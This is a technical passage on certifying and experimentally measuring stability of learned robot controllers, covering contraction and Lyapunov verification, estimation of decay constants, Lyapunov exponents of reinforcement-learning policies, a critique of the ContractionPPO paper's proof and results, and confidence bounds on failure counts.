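Harapanahalli and colleagues use the largest of these eigenvalues as a training loss, together with a penalty on metric eigenvalues above k₂. A loss of zero proves the guarantee, so no separate proof is needed after training. Their quadrotor has ten states (position, velocity, thrust and three angles). The region extends 10 metres and 5 m/s in each direction, with up to 22.5 degrees of roll and pitch. They began with a small copy of the region, divided it into 100 pieces by roll and pitch, and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including compilation, with α = 0.1, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 50.

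To follow a reference, the drone uses the law from the section on new references, u = π(x) − π(xᵣ) + uᵣ. The drone evaluates a network with two hidden layers of 32 units twice and does not search for a shortest curve during flight. The law's condition on the metric holds because the metric does not depend on the states that the inputs act on directly.

The certified constants are weak, though. With a time constant of 10 seconds and K = √50 ≈ 7.1, the bound on the error takes about 20 seconds to fall to the error's starting value. The condition also holds only inside the region, and a drone hovering at the region's centre is 0.39 radians of tilt from the nearest edge. The simplest bound that Harapanahalli and colleagues give therefore requires the drone to start within 0.39/7.1 ≈ 0.055 of the reference, or 5.5 centimetres if the whole error is in position. The earlier formula for local guarantees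 then covers disturbances only up to about 0.006 m/s². The true limits may be wider, because these figures assume that the metric uses its whole range of eigenvalues.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes another contraction check for discrete time, which compares the next states of x and x + δ for every small δ. It needs no derivatives, so it suits networks with kinks. However, it doubles the number of variables, and both sides of the inequality vanish at δ = 0, which causes the same difficulty that arises near the equilibrium.

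### Regions and run times

In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, dReal took between 114 seconds and 11 hours on six problems with two states, while α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds. When α,β-CROWN finds a violation near the inner or outer level, it moves that level to exclude the violation and keeps the boxes it has already proved, so it doesn't have to restart the proof for each candidate region.

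That advantage shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. For a cart with a pendulum, which has four states, dReal returned no answer, and α,β-CROWN took 21 hours to certify a region 330 times larger than the best earlier one. For a planar quadrotor, which has six states, 58 hours of computation proved only that no path leaves one particular level set. The researchers checked the Lyapunov function's decrease over the rest of that region by gradient search alone.

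| Study | States | Condition checked | What follows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | Contraction at rate 0.1 | Exponential convergence inside a tube; time constant 10 s | 11 minutes, with training |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 4 | Strict decrease between two levels | Entry into a small set, at no stated time | 21 hours |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | Decrease outside a ball, linear analysis inside | Exponential convergence, if the sampled step holds | Not reported |
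| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 2 | Strict decrease outside a neighbourhood | Convergence to a neighbourhood, under further conditions | 3 to 4 minutes, with training |

The ten-state system took less time to verify than the four-state one mainly because Harapanahalli and colleagues trained the networks against the verifier's bounds. They had to split their region into only 100 pieces and did not have to prove that paths stay inside it. The tutorial by Li and colleagues recommends the same kind of training. For the planar quadrotor, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

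More expressive certificates don't always give larger regions. For a pendulum, the bounded design of Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for an ordinary quadratic V. For a vehicle following a circular path, the bounded design certified 24, compared with 56 for the quadratic V.

### What the proofs assume

Each proof applies to a model. Hu and colleagues fit theirs to 50 noiseless measurements, assuming they know which terms can appear in the equations. They also derive a stricter condition that covers every model consistent with noisy data.

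Approximating motion over a time step can introduce an error even when the equations are right. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use Euler's method, which assumes that the state's velocity stays constant over each step of 0.05 seconds. Suppose a computer controls the system ẋ = 5x + u with the policy u = −42x and holds each action for 0.05 seconds. The approximate model multiplies the state by −0.85 per step, so a verifier would certify it as stable. The real system multiplies the state by −1.10 per step and diverges.

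All of these studies also let the policy act on the exact state. A real drone estimates its state from sensors, and the estimation error acts as a disturbance. The guarantees hold only if this error stays within the proof's margin. The size of that margin can be calculated from a proven convergence rate, but not from a strict decrease alone, and it may be small. For the ten-state quadrotor, the formula α/K allows a model error of only 0.014 per unit of distance from the reference. The air drag omitted in the earlier example was 0.3, about 21 times as much, although drag would help to slow the drone.

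Every guarantee applies only while the path stays in the checked region. In the Lyapunov proofs, level sets keep it there as long as disturbances are small. Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also build the actuator limits into the policy, so their Lyapunov proofs cover those limits. The quadrotor's contraction proof relies on its tube to keep the path in the region and does not account for actuator limits.

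## Measuring stability in experiments

A proof about a model applies to a real robot only if the model is accurate enough, so engineers also measure how the robot behaves. They can use recorded runs to estimate K and α or to show that claimed values are wrong, but not to prove exponential or asymptotic stability, because both properties concern unlimited time and every starting state in a region.

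### Reading K and α from a run

Divide the distance from the reference at each moment by its starting value, and call the result r(t). Exponential stability requires r(t) ≤ K·e^(−αt), or after taking logarithms

ln r(t) ≤ ln K − αt

On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, the exponential bound is a straight line that starts at K and falls with slope −α, and the measured curve has to stay below it. The curve for the cubic system ẋ = −x³ keeps flattening, and it straightens only if the time axis is logarithmic too.

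Real curves are rarely straight. When the hovering drone starts at rest a metre from its mark, it oscillates as it returns, so its curve moves above and below a line of slope −1. The slope at a single instant can be anything between 0.12 and −2.12, and a fit over half a second could give a rate far from the true one. The pattern repeats every π seconds, so comparing two points one full period apart gives α = 1 exactly. A K of 2.29 is enough for this run, but the worst starting state needs 2.62, so estimating K requires runs that start in many directions.

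Sun and colleagues fit an upper bound to the error curves rather than a line through the middle of the data. They take the curve with the largest overshoot and choose the K and α whose bound lies above the whole curve with the least area under it. They then fix K, find a rate for each of the other curves, and report a 95% quantile over the runs. For long runs, the area under the bound is close to K/α, which also limits CARL's mAUC score, so a smaller K can make up for a smaller α. This procedure gives a valid bound on the drone's run from rest, with K ≈ 1.9 and α ≈ 0.86, but this α is not the drone's decay rate.

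### The noise floor

Sensor noise, wind and rounding keep a measured error from reaching zero. If they hold it at 1% of the initial error, an exponential curve with K = 1 reaches that floor after ln(100)/α ≈ 4.6/α seconds, and later measurements reflect the noise. With a floor of 5%, only the first 3/α seconds or so of data help estimate the rate α.

Including data recorded after the error reaches its floor distorts the estimated decay rate. A bound of the form K·e^(−αt) must stay above the floor until the run ends, so a longer run forces a smaller α. For the drone with K = 2.62 and a floor of 1%, the true rate is 1 per second, but the fitted rate can't exceed 0.28 in a 20-second run or 0.09 in a one-minute run. The engineer can discard the data after the error reaches the floor or fit K·e^(−αt) + c, where c is the floor.

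Starting ten times farther away adds 2.3/α seconds of useful data, provided the system behaves the same way at that distance. Averaging 100 repeats of the same run adds the same amount, because it reduces independent sensor noise tenfold, but it does not reduce a steady offset caused by wind.

### What a finite run can refute

One run can refute specific constants. Suppose the claim for the drone is K = 2 and α = 1. The bound then allows at most 52% of the initial error after 1.34 seconds, but 60% remains in the run from rest. If the sensors can resolve that difference, the claim is false.

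A finite run in which the error stays finite cannot refute a claim of exponential stability that leaves K and α unspecified, because a large enough K and a small enough α always fit. Even the cubic system, started at x = 1 and fitted with K = 1, has a rate of 0.40 for a run of 2 time units, 0.046 for 50 and 0.0009 for 5,000. If the fitted rate keeps falling as runs get longer, and the error is still well above the noise floor, the system is probably not exponentially stable at any useful rate. Asymptotic stability without a stated speed is even harder to refute, since a slow system may still converge after the recording stops.

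### Scaling the disturbance

A sharper way to tell the two cases apart is to apply a constant disturbance, measure the error once it settles, and repeat with disturbances of several sizes. Under the linear error bound K·d̄/α, the final error can grow at most in proportion to the disturbance. With a cubic restoring force, it grows as the cube root of the disturbance. On a log-log plot of final error against disturbance size, the first case gives a line of slope 1 and the second a line of slope 1/3.

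The table adds an intermediate system, which is exponentially stable with the low local rate of 0.01.

| d | ẋ = −x + d | ẋ = −x³ + d | ẋ = −0.01x − x³ + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.046 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The intermediate system looks cubic under the larger disturbances. Its linear behaviour appears only when the error is well below 0.1, so a sensor with a resolution of 0.1 would miss it. Such a result shows that the system's exponential rate, if it has one, is too low to help against disturbances of the sizes tested.

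Stopping a test too early leads to the opposite mistake. Starting from zero, the cubic system moves at a speed of about d until its restoring force builds up. After 10 time units, the error is close to 10d for every disturbance in the table up to 0.01, so the system looks like a linear one with α = 0.1. For d = 0.0001, the cubic system needs several times 155 time units to settle. Running each test from both below and above the expected resting point guards against this, because the true final error lies between the two results.

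Tests with constant disturbances also fail to detect weak damping in modes that oscillate. The system ë = −e − ė³ + d, a spring with cubic damping, is asymptotically but not exponentially stable, yet under a constant disturbance it settles at exactly e = d. A disturbance of amplitude 0.001 that oscillates at the spring's own frequency produces an error of about 0.11, more than a hundred times the error under a constant disturbance of that size. A controller that estimates and cancels steady disturbances passes the constant test with no error, so it needs the oscillating test too.

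In experiments with real wind, error should be plotted against force instead of wind speed. Aerodynamic force grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so the error of a perfectly linear system quadruples when the speed doubles.

### Do nearby paths separate?

Both tests so far need a known target. Lyapunov exponents measure incremental stability without one. Start two copies of the closed loop a tiny distance apart and follow the gap between them. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the gap's average growth rate over a long time:

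λ = (1/t) · ln(gap at time t / initial gap)

Under incremental exponential stability with rate α, λ is at most −α along every path, so a positive λ rules out this kind of stability. For the cubic system, λ is zero, but measuring it from x = 1 gives −0.08 over 100 time units and −0.011 over 1,000. A small negative value therefore needs a second, longer measurement before it can be interpreted as a decay rate.

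*Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the maximal Lyapunov exponent under trained policies to identify which simulated environments are sensitive to their starting states. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents in every direction. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks. For each trained policy, they placed one perturbation of size 10⁻⁴ along each state dimension and simulated 1,000 steps. Every ten steps, they rescaled the perturbations and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. They averaged over 20 starting states and trained each policy three times.

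SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks, a point mass and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, where the rewards favour holding the system at a fixed place. On the walking and running robots, all three algorithms had positive exponents, but the sum of the exponents was negative. Together, these results mean that the paths separate but stay in a bounded region, which is characteristic of chaos. Dreamer V3 earned 973 points out of a possible 1,000 for keeping a two-legged robot standing, with an exponent of 0.169. If that is growth per step, a gap of 10⁻⁴ between two paths reaches 1 after about 55 steps.

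The rewards allow this chaos because they ignore parts of the state, but the chaos makes training harder. Young and Pugeault cite a theorem showing that the discounted return may vary erratically with the policy's parameters once λ exceeds −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for their γ of 0.99.

One attempt to reduce the exponents added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training, equal to the variance between three possible futures that the algorithm predicts from the same state. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks, but it became negative only for the point mass. It fell from 0.169 to 0.065 for the standing robot and rose from 0.015 to 0.024 for one of the pole tasks.

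Young and Pugeault's later method, GIFT, fine-tunes a trained policy. It runs the policy from 128 starting states and keeps the path with the highest reward. It then continues training with a new reward that is highest when the next observation matches the point after the nearest one on that path. The new reward has the same form as CARL's but uses ordinary distance instead of a learned metric.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
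|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Walker, walk | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Walker, run | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 0.064 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walk | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.206 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

For SAC, the exponents fell by a factor of 8 to 56. Young and Pugeault also report a reduction of about an order of magnitude for PPO, but in their results PPO's exponents fell by at most a factor of about three, and on one task the exponent rose. PPO's exponents on the humanoid tasks are misleading because its policies barely performed those tasks, earning between 12 and 84 points out of 1,000. A robot that has collapsed can move very predictably, so an exponent is informative only alongside the reward.

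No exponent in the table is negative, so none of these policies passes the test for incremental exponential stability. This is expected for walking. If one copy of a robot is slightly ahead of another in the same gait, a policy without a clock doesn't correct the lead, so the gap persists. GIFT's reward doesn't penalise such a lead, because its target is always the successor of the nearest point. The best one can expect is an exponent near zero, which SAC with GIFT achieves.

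Policies that hold a fixed pose can do better, and the linearisation from the first section tests them directly. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) evaluates 94 closed loops that control rotations and rigid motions, 55 of them with an actuator error. The researchers subtract the action that each policy takes at the target, so that the target is an equilibrium, and estimate the slopes of the step-to-step map by finite differences. The largest eigenvalue magnitude was 0.873. By this estimate, all 94 loops are locally exponentially stable, and small errors eventually shrink by at least about 13% per step. Changing the size of the finite differences moved the estimates for the 39 policies by at most 0.00014, far too little to reach the stability limit of 1. The test does not estimate the region of attraction.

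Finite-time exponents can cover a region of starting states. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, compute the fastest rate at which nearby paths separate over a window of T steps, for each starting state on a grid. If σ is the largest exponent in a convex region, the distance between two paths that start there grows by a factor of at most e^(σT) by the end of the window. With σ = 0.1 and T = 20, that factor is 7.4. The bound does not cover earlier steps. If σ were negative and the region mapped into itself, applying the bound to successive windows would prove incremental exponential stability. But σ has to be the maximum over all states in the region, and a grid includes only some of them.

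Nasir and Zenati also simulate paths from many random starts and count where they end. This detects a failure that exponents do not, since nearby paths can converge to each other in a place where the robot was not meant to stop. To distinguish traps from places that paths only pass through, they restart the simulation at each such place and measure the share of runs that still reach the goal.

### ContractionPPO's method

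*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) combines a claimed contraction certificate with tests on a real robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1 trained to hold a handstand on a moving platform.

The policy network receives the joint angles and outputs target angles, which a conventional feedback loop turns into motor torques 200 times a second. A second network receives a fuller state: joint angles, joint velocities, and the position and velocity of the centre of mass, which the simulator knows but the robot does not. It outputs a matrix Θ, and the metric is M = ΘᵀΘ. With e as the difference between the actual and desired state and V = eᵀMe, the contraction loss is

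max(0, (V̇ + αV)/V + ε)

where ε is a safety margin. Dividing by V corrects the imbalance near the target that plain penalties have. Training minimises PPO's usual loss, plus 0.01 times the contraction loss, plus a penalty when the eigenvalues of M leave a chosen range. With 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, it took about two hours on a desktop computer. The robot itself runs only the policy.

The loss is weaker than the contraction condition because, like the hydraulic filter, it tests only the direction of the current error e. The desired state also includes the target joint angles, which the policy itself outputs. A small error in those angles therefore shows that the joints follow the policy's targets, but not that the robot is approaching a fixed goal. In the published formula, the contraction loss also depends only on the metric's weights, although the researchers describe training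 the metric and the policy jointly.

### Why the certificate does not follow

Zinage and colleagues require

AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + αM ≤ 0

which gives V̇ ≤ −αV. Since V is a squared distance, the distance itself shrinks at a rate of only α/2. Tsukamoto and colleagues, whose theorem they cite, have 2αM in this condition for that reason. Yet the error bound in *ContractionPPO* uses e^(−αt) and a ball of radius K·d̄/α. The condition supports only e^(−αt/2) and a ball of twice that radius.

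The first term of the bound is also wrong. It uses the initial squared distance V where the original theorem uses the length of a path. If M is the identity matrix and the initial error is 0.1, the printed bound limits the error at time zero to 0.01, a tenth of its actual value.

The theorem meant to provide the certificate fails because of a sign error. The researchers rescale the left-hand side of the condition by M, which turns αM into αI. They bound each remaining term using limits on the networks' slopes and on the robot's dynamics. If c is the sum of these bounds, the largest eigenvalue of the whole expression is at most c + α. Their proof starts with +αI but ends with c − α, so they conclude that the closed loop contracts whenever c is smaller than α.

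The one-dimensional system ẋ = x − x³ for x between −1 and 1, with no control and M = 1, is a counterexample. The slope 1 − 3x² lies between −2 and 1, so c is 4. With α = 5, the theorem implies that all paths converge to each other. But −1, 0 and 1 are equilibria, so paths that start at these points stay there and never meet.

With the correct sign, the bound is c + α, which is always positive, so the theorem can't certify any system. Choosing other constants doesn't help. The sum c adds the magnitudes of the terms and ignores their signs, so strong stabilising feedback raises it just as destabilising feedback does. A useful bound would have to keep the signs, as the interval method of Harapanahalli and colleagues does. The lemma that should determine the margin ε is also unproved, because its stated proof only repeats the claim.

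A more basic obstacle is that the policy does not receive the robot's position from the sensors. If two copies of the robot start 10 centimetres apart, with the same joint angles and velocities, on a platform that moves the same way at every point, they receive the same observations and take the same actions, so they stay 10 centimetres apart. Position is part of the state that the metric covers, so on such a platform the full closed loop cannot contract under any bounded metric.

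### What the handstand tests show

The experiments are evidence about the trained policy whether or not the certificate holds. In simulation, the researchers commanded the robot to do a handstand inside a circle of radius 0.8 metres while the platform moved along random smooth curves. Each curve had between 10 and 50 control points. More points made the motion faster, and fewer kept the platform at steep angles for longer. Each method ran for 2,500 episodes, 500 at each of five settings. The researchers compared their method with plain PPO, RMA (a method that infers features of its surroundings from the robot's recent motion) and TumblerNet, all trained with the same reward.

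The text and the table of results disagree about the failure rates.

| Method | Failure rate in the table | Failure rate in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0.00 | 10% |
| RMA | 0.20 | 38% |
| Plain PPO | 0.99 | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 1.00 | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with M fixed at the identity | 1.00 | not stated |

The text also describes ContractionPPO's failures as rising gradually with the number of control points, while the table has 0.00 at every setting. The project page, *ContractionPPO*, repeats the table's figures for the four named methods. The text may describe an earlier round of tests, but the researchers don't explain the difference. The methods rank in the same order in both versions, with ContractionPPO ahead by a wide margin.

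The failure of the fixed metric supports training with a state-dependent one. With M equal to the identity, the loss requires Euclidean distance to shrink at every moment. A robot regaining its balance may first have to increase that distance, as the hovering drone does, and a learned metric can permit this. However, the result comes from a single task, and two of the competitors failed almost completely, which suggests that the task suited them badly.

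The researchers then tested the real robot in a wind tunnel at 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 m/s, although training had included no wind. The robot stayed within the circle at all four speeds, with larger temporary deviations at higher speeds. They did not report the same wind tests for the other methods, so the effect of the contraction loss on wind resistance remains unmeasured. In the tests without wind, PPO, RMA and TumblerNet all drifted out of the circle. The researchers also used the method to stabilise the Booster T1 humanoid robot on a moving platform.

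None of these results measures K or α. A robot that stays inside a circle for the length of a test may be converging, circling or drifting slowly outwards. The four wind speeds would almost allow the scaling test, since the force at 9.6 m/s is about four times the force at 4.8 m/s. A fourfold increase in the final error would fit a linear bound, while a 1.6-fold increase would fit a cubic restoring force. The researchers plot the paths but do not report the final error at each speed. They also omit α and the eigenvalue limits from their list of training settings, so a reader cannot calculate the error ball that the measurements should stay within.

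### How much a failure count proves

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, the chance of no failures in 2,500 episodes is (1 − p)^2500, which drops to 5% at p ≈ 0.0012. Observing zero failures therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.12%. For each setting, with 500 episodes, the limit is 0.6%. But the table gives only two decimals, so up to 12 failures in 2,500 would still round to 0.00. With 12 failures, the limit rises to about 0.8%.

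Hardware tests prove much less because there are few of them. If each wind speed was tested once, four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. CARL's tests used five starts per robot, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The same limits apply to fitted constants. If an engineer takes the largest K seen in 100 independent runs, the chance that the next run exceeds it is at most 1 in 101, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, but the worst possible run may have a much larger K. Sun and colleagues attach a guarantee of this kind to their fitted rates, but their proposition as printed bounds the probability that a new run exceeds the 95% quantile at 95%, when the bound should be about 5%.

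The observed average is a riskier estimate than a confidence bound. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) compares the two for robot policies tested in new conditions. The average was too optimistic about half the time, while the bounds held in about 95% of cases. The method requires researchers to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep testing until the result looks good, they need a bound that stays valid whenever they stop.

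Every such bound holds only for the distribution of conditions from which the runs were drawn. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over one distribution of environments, which may include objects, lighting and starting positions. The 2,500 handstands sample platform motions in a simulator without wind, so the limit of 0.12% doesn't apply to a real robot in a wind tunnel, or even to the simulated robot on a platform that moves differently. If 2% of the episodes in use fall outside the tested conditions and the policy fails in all of them, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%.
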